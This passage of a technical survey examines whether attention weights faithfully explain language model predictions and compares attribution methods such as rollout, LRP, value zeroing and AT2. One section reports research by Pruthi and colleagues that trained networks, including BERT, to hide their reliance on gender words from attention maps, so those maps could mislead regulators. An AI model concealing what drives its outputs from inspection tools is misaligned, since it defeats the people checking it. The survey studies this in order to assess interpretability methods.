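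In one negative film review, the original attention weights highlighted "waste" in "what a waste of time". A search for alternative weights found a set that highlighted "was" instead, and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. For many texts in every task, the distance between the original and alternative weights came close to its maximum. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words are decisive.

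The formula for $p$ explains why such weights are easy to find. Here is an example with invented scores, in which negative numbers count towards a negative review:

| | "what" | "a" | "waste" | Weighted sum | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $s_j$ | −4 | −6 | −5 | | |
| Original weights | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −5.0 | 0.007 |
| Alternative weights | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | −5.0 | 0.007 |

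The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.28. "What" and "a" have strongly negative scores because the recurrent network has spread information from "waste" to its neighbours. Even without such spreading, many different sets of weights could give the same prediction, because it depends on one sum and an average IMDb review has 179 weights to adjust.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two objections. The first is that the alternative weights don't belong to any model. The attention layer and the classifier were trained together, but Jain and Wallace kept the classifier and replaced the attention layer's output separately for every text. The experiment doesn't show that a single trained model could produce all the alternative weights. The second objection is that several explanations can be valid at once, so attention can be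 "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". If a review calls a film both a waste of time and badly acted, either phrase may be a fair explanation of a negative prediction.

Jain and Wallace had anticipated both objections. They acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights and that a text may support several explanations, but held that a model should then highlight all of them. They concluded that one cannot say the model made a prediction because it attended to particular words. For these networks, this conclusion still holds despite the objections if "because" means that other weights would have led to another prediction. The actual weights may still be informative, since the model computed its output from them.

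Later work traced part of the effect to the recurrent networks. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe experiments by Mohankumar and colleagues, who noticed that these networks give all the words in a text very similar vectors. If the vectors are nearly the same, moving attention weight between them can hardly change the prediction. When Mohankumar and colleagues trained networks to keep the vectors distinct, removing highly weighted words changed decisions more easily.

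### Removing positions until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided the problem of invented weights by removing positions from trained classifiers. The classifiers identified the topic of a question or the rating of a review from five or ten possible answers. Serrano and Smith set a position's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and checked whether the predicted class changed. Because they left the vectors unchanged, they tested only whether the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer correctly, which is an easier standard to meet than explaining the whole model.

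In one type of model, the last attention layer gave each sentence a weight. Serrano and Smith compared removing the sentence with the highest weight and removing a random one. In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the top sentence changed the model's decision but removing the random one didn't. The reverse was much rarer, so the weights carried some information about which sentences affected the decision. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer. One likely reason is repetition. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

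The researchers therefore removed positions one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order and with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. Attention usually needed fewer removals than the random order but more than the gradient. In every model that mixed words before the attention layer, texts where the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models that attended over hundreds of individual words, the decision often stayed the same until most of the words were gone.

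Repetition slows down every ranking, so it can't explain why attention did worse than the gradient. Part of the gradient's advantage may come from its sign. Ranking by gradient puts positions that support the decision first, whereas a large attention weight may belong to a position that favours another class. Serrano and Smith mention this possibility as a limitation.

The amount of mixing mattered again. Networks that let each word's vector draw on only two neighbours on each side changed their decisions much sooner than recurrent networks. Networks with no mixing changed theirs sooner still, and their attention weights ranked the words about as well as the gradient, or better.

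### Four tests of the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter thought the original question was worth asking and proposed four tests for answering it in a particular case. They ran the tests on the two-class tasks Jain and Wallace had used, with the same kind of recurrent network.

The simplest test is to give every word an equal weight and retrain the model. If it performs as well as before, it didn't need attention, and its attention map can't explain much. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for a task about types of anaemia. On a set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped the news articles and a set of sports posts from the remaining tests,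 because one can learn little about attention in general by showing that the weights don't matter in such tasks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied between runs. On SST, the attention maps stayed similar. For hospital records classified as not showing diabetes, they differed a great deal. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those records less striking. But it is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the maps as explanations, since two equally good models can highlight different words in the same record.

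Wiegreffe and Pinter also transferred the recurrent network's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, so no information can pass between words. If the weights are higher for informative words, they should help this model too. The table shows the simpler model's F1 with weights from different sources.

| Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
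| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights worked better than those the simple model learned for itself, in all four tasks. They are clearly not arbitrary.

The bottom row comes from the fourth test, which met the objection that nobody had shown a real model with misleading weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second recurrent network to match the predictions of the first while attending as differently as possible. For each text, training minimised

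$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original network, $a$ is the adversary, KL is another measure of distance between sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. On IMDb, an adversary reached an average JSD of 0.615 from the original weights with an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original network. On the diabetes task, a similar distance reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. So real models with very different attention maps and nearly the same predictions do exist, but how far the maps can differ depends on the task. For a given change in the predictions, Jain and Wallace's method had found larger differences than any trained model achieved.

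Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the adversaries' weights usually helped the simple model less than the original weights did, and on SST and IMDb even less than equal weights. They take this as evidence that the original attention had learned something real about the words. That is a reasonable conclusion about the task, but it doesn't show that the recurrent network used those words in the way its attention weights suggest. Pruthi and colleagues examined similar adversaries and found that most of the attention went to a single uninformative word. A recurrent network can still classify the text from that position because it has carried information there from other words. The simple model fails because it can't carry information from one word to another.

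### Training a model to hide what it uses

As the experiment with biographies of surgeons and other physicians showed, Pruthi and colleagues could train a recurrent network to conceal its use of particular words. The penalty they added during training was

$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j\Big)$$

where $I$ is the set of words to hide, such as "she" and "Mr". The penalty is zero when these words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches one.

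The method also worked on BERT, making this one of the few results in the dispute to come from a Transformer. The researchers prevented gender words and other words from attending to each other, so that information about gender couldn't move to the other words' positions. Only the position that BERT uses for classification could attend to both groups. From that position, the largest share of attention that any head gave to gender words fell from 99.7% before the penalty to less than 0.001% after it, while accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 97.1%. BERT reached 95.0% without any gender words, which suggests that the penalized model still used them, even though checking the attention of every head would not have revealed it.

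Simpler models could still use words that received very little attention weight, and they did so in two ways. On a task that required identifying a person's gender, researchers set the weights on the gender words to exactly zero after training. The recurrent network still got over 99% right because it had already passed the information to neighbouring positions. A model that didn't mix information between positions fell to about 50%. It had kept tiny weights on the gender words and made their vectors much longer, so the words still contributed to the prediction until their weights were set to zero.

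To test whether the maps would mislead people, the researchers showed three graduate students 50 biographies with highlighted words and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes in 66% of cases with the original attention maps and in none with the manipulated ones. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, from 1 to 4. The original maps scored 3.00, the manipulated maps 2.67, and maps from adversaries of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter trained 1.00. The sample was very small, though the students' answers agreed almost perfectly.

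Pruthi and colleagues also criticised the earlier tests, agreeing with Wiegreffe and Pinter that nobody would have relied on Jain and Wallace's alternative weights as an explanation, because no model produced them. The models built by Pruthi and colleagues do produce the misleading maps. This matters most when a model's developer has a reason to mislead, for example when a regulator accepts attention maps as evidence that a hiring system ignores gender.

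### Weights have no sign

A word with a large attention weight can still count against the prediction, because attention weights are never negative and so don't show the direction of a word's effect. Suppose a review contains "good" and "horrible", and a classifier computes the probability that the review is negative. If "good" has a score of −1 and a weight of 0.6, and "horrible" has a score of 4 and a weight of 0.4, the weighted sum is 1.0 and the probability is 0.73. The attention map highlights "good" more strongly, although "good" lowered the probability. Removing "good" and rescaling the weight on "horrible" to 1 raises the probability to 0.98.

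In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often the input with the largest weight works against the model's answer. They removed that input and compared the model's confidence in its original answer before and after. They counted a rise in confidence as a violation, because the largest weight is supposed to mark the main reason for the answer. They removed inputs in three different ways and averaged the results, since a model may react to damaged text for reasons unrelated to the missing word.

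| Score for each input | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient, ignoring its sign | 15% | 7% | 25% |

Here the gradient is the effect of a small change in the attention weight. The third row shows that adding a sign helps a great deal. But the measure in the last row, like the plain weights, has no sign, and its violation rate is still far lower than theirs. So besides the missing direction of effect, much of the problem must be that the largest weight often falls on the wrong input. The test also counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one, so the percentages don't show how much these inputs lowered confidence in the answer.

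Norm-based scores also had many violations because a length, like an attention weight, has no sign. Liu and colleagues found that violations generally became more common as they added layers to their text classifiers. Standard faithfulness tests failed to detect the difference because they remove or keep many inputs at once, which hides an error in the top-ranked input.

### What the explanation is for

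Several of these disagreements disappear once the purpose of the explanation is clear. Bastings and Filippova observed that the goal in most papers was to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction, and they saw no good reason to use attention for that. Input saliency methods, which include gradients and leave-one-out, measure each word's effect along the whole path from input to output. An attention weight describes one point on that path, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when those researchers could have used the gradients instead.

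Bibal and colleagues reply that attention comes with the model, so it would be useful if attention could explain predictions without additional tools. This is a weak reason to choose it today, because computing a gradient takes only one extra pass through the model. But saliency methods have problems too. Deleting a word can create a text unlike anything in the training data, and a list of scores doesn't show how words act together. Bastings and Filippova didn't endorse a particular method, and they considered attention's role inside a model a good research topic.

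Whether attention weights succeed as an explanation depends on its purpose. Jain and Wallace wanted faithful explanations, which developers need to correct a system such as the example in Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, which predicts rain because it has learned that the god of thunder is angry. If an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of alternative weights is no objection, but researchers have to ask people whether the highlighted words make sense. Bibal and colleagues describe a study by Vashishth and colleagues that tested plausibility but not faithfulness, in which people judged whether the three highest-weighted words in 200 examples were relevant and agreed closely with each other.

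Experiments are needed to find out whether a model can do without attention, whether another set of weights gives the same output, and whether removing a word lowers the model's confidence. Calling attention "an explanation" doesn't answer these questions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) takes a sensible approach. It relies on Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument to justify explaining legal predictions by attention over the sentences of a case, but it also removes the sentences with the highest attention and checks how the predictions change.

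### What carries over to Transformers

The original experiments covered only a small part of what people now use attention maps for. Jain and Wallace tested both an older form of attention and the scaled dot products that Transformers use, with similar results, but always in a single layer. Serrano and Smith warned that models with several heads, or with attention between all positions of a text, might behave differently. Their removal test also needs adjusting for a language model, because almost any disturbance can change the top token when the model chooses from a whole vocabulary, whereas a choice among ten topics is harder to change.

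The argument about sign also applies to Transformers, because a softmax never produces negative weights. Liu and colleagues also tested two Transformers that answer questions about images, and in one of them, about 40% of the top-weighted inputs were violations. Transformers have the problem of mixed vectors too, and the experiment with BERT showed that their use of a word can be hidden.

Different attention weights within one head can give the same output, as Brunner and colleagues proved for BERT. But in a deep model, changing the weights in an early layer also changes the queries, keys and values in later layers. Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights in models without such later layers, so their easy success is weak evidence about a Transformer's prediction. Shuffling the weights was harmless in recurrent networks because the vectors at different positions were very similar.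 This may be less of a problem in BERT, where most positions remain identifiable.

The finding that a model barely needs attention carries over least to other tasks and models. Classifying a single text is unusually easy for a recurrent network without attention. Translation is harder, and when Pruthi and colleagues gave all source words equal weights, translation quality fell from 24.4 to 18.5 on the BLEU scale, where higher is better. A Transformer can't use context at all without attention, but that doesn't make any particular head's attention map a good explanation of a prediction.

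A more recent paper, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), supports the same conclusion for a generative language model. It examined instructions not to use a certain word, which the model sometimes disobeyed. In the hardest cases, the average attention on the forbidden word within the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The average attention on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. No one could have predicted from these averages which instruction would work. But they cover all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in the few heads that matter.

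## Turning attention into importance scores for the input

A Transformer produces hundreds of attention patterns for one text, but a person who asks why it wrote "Sally" usually wants a single score for each input token. Averaging the weights over all heads and layers gives such a score, but it counts a head that copies names and a head that puts all its weight on the attention sink equally. Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to combine the weights, often using gradients, value vectors or experiments on the input.

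### Following attention back through the layers

A head in a late layer attends to positions whose vectors already mix information from several tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace that head's attention back to the input tokens, called attention rollout and attention flow. Both average the attention weights across heads in each layer and treat the model as a network in which these weights link each layer's positions to those in the layer below.

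Rollout treats each weight as the share of information that passes along a link. It multiplies the shares along every path from an input token to the position of interest, then adds up the paths. Because each position also keeps its own vector in the residual stream, rollout first averages each layer's attention pattern $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, in which every position attends only to itself:

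$$\hat A = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2\, \hat A_1$$

Take the two tokens "Aunt Sally" in a model with two layers, and suppose that "Sally" attends to "Aunt" with a weight of 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2. "Aunt" can attend only to itself. Averaging with the identity halves the two weights to 0.3 and 0.1, and multiplying gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.37 & 0.63 \end{pmatrix}$$

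The bottom row is for "Sally". Information from "Aunt" can reach that position directly in layer 2, which contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. It can also arrive in layer 1 and stay at that position through layer 2, which contributes 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Adding the two gives "Aunt" a score of 0.37, compared with 0.2 in the last layer alone.

Attention flow treats the same links as pipes with limited capacity and computes the most that could pass from each input token to the final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest link, so the two paths from "Aunt" carry 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.4. "Sally" gets 0.7. The scores need not sum to one because each token's flow is computed separately. Flow is also much slower than rollout. By Abnar and Zuidema's estimates, doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by four for rollout and by sixteen for flow.

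They tested both methods on a six-layer Transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The table shows the rank correlation of each kind of score with these changes and with input gradients. The bottom row comes from a test on 100 texts with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

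| Compared with | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of blanking out each word, verb task | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients, verb task | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gradients, sentiment of sentences (DistilBERT) | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The improvement is large in a small model with a task that usually depends on one word, but too small to matter in DistilBERT.

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) cites a theoretical result in favour of attention flow, a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention flows are Shapley values, while raw attention weights cannot be. Shapley values, from game theory, divide a payoff among players according to what each adds, on average, to every possible group of the others. Here the payoff is the flow through the attention network, so the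 proof guarantees that the flow is divided fairly but doesn't show that it reflects the model's prediction.

### What rollout leaves out

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally in every layer. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) checked this in BERT-like models by comparing the length of the vector a position receives from other positions with the length of the vector it keeps from itself. Other positions contributed considerably less than half of the total. If attention counted for a fifth of each layer in the example above, "Aunt" would score 0.16 instead of 0.37.

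The method also ignores the value vectors and the MLPs, so a position with a large weight but a tiny contribution still gets a high score. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout to compare models, but describes it as showing how attention spreads, not how the model's internal vectors change.

The scores also don't depend on which output needs explaining. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point about image classifiers, where rollout gives the same map whichever class scores highest. At the end of the Aunt Sally text, rollout would give the same scores for "Sally" as for any other next word, so it can't explain why the model preferred one word to another.

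The most serious problem for language models comes from the causal mask. Tokens can pass information only forwards, so each layer moves more of the total score towards the start of the text. Suppose that every position puts a weight of just 0.2 on the first token and the model has 32 layers. Each layer then moves 10% of the remaining score to the first token, and rollout gives that token a final score of $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or 97%. Real attention sinks often have much larger weights. Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for models that attend in both directions and warned that using it on a generative model requires first adjusting for how many tokens each position can attend to.

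*AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on generative models anyway. On a dataset of questions about short passages, rollout found the relevant text with an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect. On images, rollout gave much of its score to the last two patches, possibly because of the mask.

### Combining attention with gradients

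Gradients can connect attention to a particular output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero and average the rest over the heads:

$$\bar A = \text{average over heads of } \max\!\left(0,\; A \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}\right), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A\, R$$

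Here $y$ is the logit we want to explain, and the multiplication in the first formula is cell by cell. The table of scores $R$ starts as the identity matrix because each position holds only its own token before the first layer. The second formula then updates $R$ layer by layer, which carries scores through intermediate positions much as rollout does.

Suppose one head gives "Sally" a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.5, and another gives it 0.9 with a gradient of −0.2. The products are 0.30 and −0.18. Setting the negative product to zero gives an average of 0.15. A plain average of the weights would be 0.75, mostly from the second head, which worked against the prediction.

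The method also deals with attention sinks. The gradient for an attention weight equals the dot product of that position's value vector with the gradient at the head's output, so a position with a value vector close to zero gets a score close to zero however much attention it receives. Like norm-based analysis, the method accounts for value vectors, but it also accounts for whether they help the chosen output.

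The method can't show that a word counted against the answer, because it discards negative products. Gradients also measure only the effect of a small change in any one weight, which may be slight when the model is almost certain of its answer. Chefer and colleagues tested the method mainly on models that combine images with text or detect objects in images, so their results provide little evidence about long generated answers. Eggen and colleagues describe a related method, Grad-SAM, which discards negative gradients and averages the products over all heads and layers without following paths between layers.

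### Passing the prediction's score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and divides it among the parts that produced it, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the scores in each layer should add up to the logit. As a result, scores remain comparable across layers, according to *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which uses them while a model is generating text. For an ordinary linear layer, each input $i$ receives a share of the relevance of each output $j$ in proportion to what it contributed:

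$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the input's value times the connecting weight. If an output has a relevance of 5 and its two inputs contributed 8 and 2, they receive 4 and 1. If they contributed 8 and −3, they receive 8 and −3, so unlike the method of Chefer and colleagues, LRP can show that something counted against the prediction.

Attention needs special rules because a head multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, passes half to the values and half to the weights. It sends the weights' half back through the softmax to the attention scores and splits it equally between queries and keys. For a head that moves information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt",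 CP-LRP gives credit only for the information moved. AttnLRP also gives the second "Aunt" some credit for supplying the query that made the head attend to "Sally".

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split makes the scores depend on the order in which a program multiplies its inputs. Suppose a function multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, the last number receives 12 and the others 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the first number receives 12 instead. Leave-one-out, which sets each number to zero in turn, gives all three a score of 24 in both cases. When two image classifiers computed the same function in different orders, the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was only 0.79. Those classifiers had no softmax. In standard attention, the softmax prevents such a direct reordering,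 so the experiment doesn't show how large the problem is there.

You and colleagues also compared several methods with leave-one-out in BERT. They masked each token in turn and measured the change in the logit.

| Method | Correlation, SST sentences | Correlation, IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

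Integrated gradients add up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. CP-LRP's advantage on SST came mostly from ignoring the softmax in the middle and later layers. This may be partly because the softmax rule relies on a linear approximation, which works badly when removing a token would change the attention weights a lot. On the longer IMDb reviews, the two versions of LRP performed about equally well, and neither agreed closely with leave-one-out.

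LRP takes little compute once its rules are defined. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a version that takes one backward pass with modified gradients and multiplies the result by the input. But every type of layer needs a rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* notes that early versions for Transformers omitted the MLP blocks, so they left out much of the calculation.

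### Removing one position's value

Value zeroing measures a position's influence by experiment instead of deriving it from weights or gradients. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced the method. For each layer, the researcher sets the value vector at one position to zero, leaves the attention weights alone and recomputes the layer's output at every other position. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ is the difference in direction between the original output and the altered one:

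$$\text{score}_{ij} = 1 - \cos\!\big(x_i,\; x_i^{\text{without } j}\big)$$

Removing a sink whose value is close to zero hardly changes anything, so the sink scores low. The comparison covers the whole layer, including the MLP and the residual stream, whereas rollout gives the residual stream a fixed weight of one half. To get scores for the input, researchers can multiply the tables for all layers together, as in rollout.

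The score measures how much a vector changed, but not whether the change favoured "Sally" or another word. The original tests covered only models that attend in both directions, and according to the paper, nobody has a gold standard for what happens inside a model. Value zeroing is also slow on large models because it repeats the calculation for every position.

### Learning which heads to trust

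Another approach is to learn from data how informative each head's attention weights are. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a model reads a report of an American football game and then states the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attends to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the kicker's three field goals, while two others attend to unrelated words. Averaging all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

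Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient. The score of a source $s$, which can be a token or a sentence, is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\text{layers } \ell}\; \sum_{\text{heads } h} \theta_{\ell h}\; a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the generated words give to the source in that head, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient. Training finds the coefficients in three steps:

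1. Take a text with a generated answer and hide a random half of the sources from all heads.
2. Measure the probability that the model would still generate the same answer.
3. Adjust the coefficients so that the total score of the visible sources predicts this probability as well as possible.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 texts with 32 random removals each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new answer then took less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights. The usual alternative, fitting a separate set of scores for each answer, took at least 32 forward passes per answer for similar quality. At that rate, AT2 uses less total compute than the alternative after about 2,000 answers.

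In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, AT2 consistently predicted the effect of removing sources better than averaged attention and gradients did, and about as well as the separate fits. Coefficients trained on a general dataset worked nearly as well as those trained on the specific task. The model also answered questions more accurately when asked again with only the passages AT2 scored highest.

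These results are good evidence that attention weights contain useful information about which sources matter, even where their plain average is misleading. In Phi-3.5-mini, the average did quite badly and AT2 did well. But a high coefficient shows only that a head's attention predicts the effect of removing a source. The effect may come from another head that attends to the same words.

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network called ExpNet to predict which words annotators would mark as justifying the label. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, twelve from the classification position to the token and twelve in the other direction. Some of the annotations came from people and others from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but people annotated or checked the test sets. In each experiment, ExpNet was trained on two tasks and tested on a third.

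| Method | Sentiment | Grammaticality | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

The numbers are F1 scores for agreement with the annotations. ExpNet did best on all three tasks, though its lead on grammaticality is less impressive because every existing method did worse than random choice there. Because the target is human judgement, the scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. If BERT classified a post as hateful because of a username, ExpNet would still tend to highlight the insult a person would point to. Mihaila prefers human judgement as a standard because tests of faithfulness have problems of their own.

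### Testing scores by removing or keeping tokens

Most tests of faithfulness change the input and observe the output. A test of comprehensiveness removes the tokens with the highest scores. If those tokens mattered, the output should change a lot. A test of sufficiency keeps only those tokens, and the output should stay much the same. Deletion and insertion curves repeat the process in small steps.

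For the Aunt Sally text, removing "Sally" should make the model less likely to end with that name. Keeping only "Sally" and the final "Aunt" might preserve the prediction, but "Sally Aunt" is unlike the text the model normally processes. If the prediction changes, the scores may be wrong, or the strange input may have caused the change. The problem grows with the number of missing words. It also affects comprehensiveness, because deleting random words can damage a text enough to change the output.

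Tests can also disagree about which method is better. On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP did. You et al. then removed tokens cumulatively, once from the highest-scoring down and once from the lowest-scoring up, and measured the gap between the two curves. AttnLRP scored highest at 0.83, followed by CP-LRP at 0.79 and leave-one-out at 0.78. A method can therefore outperform the standard that another test judges it against. One possible explanation is repetition, as in Serrano and Smith's removal tests. If two words carry the same clue, leave-one-out gives each a low score, although removing both might change the prediction.

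Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler test in 2024 that treats each score as a probability instead of removing whole groups of tokens. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps its starting vector 80% of the time and has it set to zero otherwise. The test then compares the model's output probabilities with the original ones. For comprehensiveness, it swaps the probabilities, so the same token keeps its vector only 20% of the time.

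This creates a new bias, because a method with higher scores keeps more of the text. Suppose one method gives four tokens scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. Both rank the tokens identically, but the first keeps 2 tokens on average and the second only 1.2. The first will usually look better on sufficiency simply because it keeps more text.

### A comparison with equal amounts of text

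Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct for this bias. They raise all of a method's scores to the same power and choose the power so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. In the example above, squaring the first method's scores gives exactly the second method's, so both would now get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for many values of $\pi$ and report the area under the resulting curve.

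The bias can be large. In an early version of the paper, the uncorrected test on film reviews with Llama gave random scores a sufficiency of 0.132 and last-layer attention 0.052, but the random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17.

Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention for one generated token at a time. It multiplies each position's value vector by the gradient at the attention output and by a weight for the position, and sets negative results to zero. The weight is the match between query and key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Using this instead of the softmax weight spreads the scores over more tokens.

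The table gives averages over five datasets, three of classification and two of text generation. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Sufficiency: attention | Sufficiency: random | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: random | Comprehensiveness: Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.919 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.461 | 0.365 | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.520 |
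| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.619 | 0.510 | 0.416 | 0.377 | 0.420 |

Last-layer attention did better than random on sufficiency in all three models, so the words with the most attention were fairly good at preserving the output on their own. On comprehensiveness, it did slightly worse than random in the smaller Llama and slightly better in Mistral, so removing those words changed the output about as much as removing random ones. Repetition in the input would produce this pattern, since the remaining words can still support the same answer.

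Grad-ELLM clearly led on comprehensiveness only in the smaller Llama. In the other two models, it beat attention by 0.013 and 0.004. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers it combines for each dataset and model using the same test they report, which gives it an advantage over methods without such tuning. On sufficiency, no method was best throughout, and plain last-layer attention had the highest average in the 70-billion-parameter model.

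Averaging over all values of $\pi$ hides the fact that most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remains. People usually want an explanation to pick out a few words, and most of these methods have not been shown to do better than chance on selections that small.

The results also depend on details of the test. In the early version of the paper, attention did worse than random on sufficiency in both smaller models (0.278 against 0.379 for Llama and 0.307 against 0.333 for Mistral). That version drew three random samples for each text instead of 15 and differed in other settings. When Huang and Chan kept the original text's attention patterns fixed while altering the tokens, attention did better than random on comprehensiveness in the smaller Llama (0.516 against 0.466). On deletion and insertion curves for the classification tasks, attention did clearly better than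 random in both smaller models, and also better than Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan attribute Grad-ELLM's weaker result to its scores being spread out, so that a little noise can change their order.

A claim that one method is more faithful than another should therefore come with the name of the test, the share of text kept and the result for random scores. Without the random baseline, a reader can't tell whether 0.768 is good.

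### Choosing a method

The choice depends on how many predictions need explaining and on whether the explanation has to show what the model used. The times below are Huang and Chan's averages for one film review with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Need | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction from a short prompt | Remove each word or sentence and run the model again | One forward pass per removal |
| One prediction from a long prompt | Attention with gradients, or LRP | About one forward and one backward pass per output token; 0.32 seconds for Grad-ELLM |
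| How far each position affects the others, layer by layer | Value zeroing | 45 seconds |
| Thousands of answers from the same model | AT2 | About 64,000 forward passes once, then less than one per answer |
| Highlights that match human judgement | ExpNet | Annotated examples for training, then very little |
| A rough overview of a small model that attends in both directions | Rollout | One forward pass |

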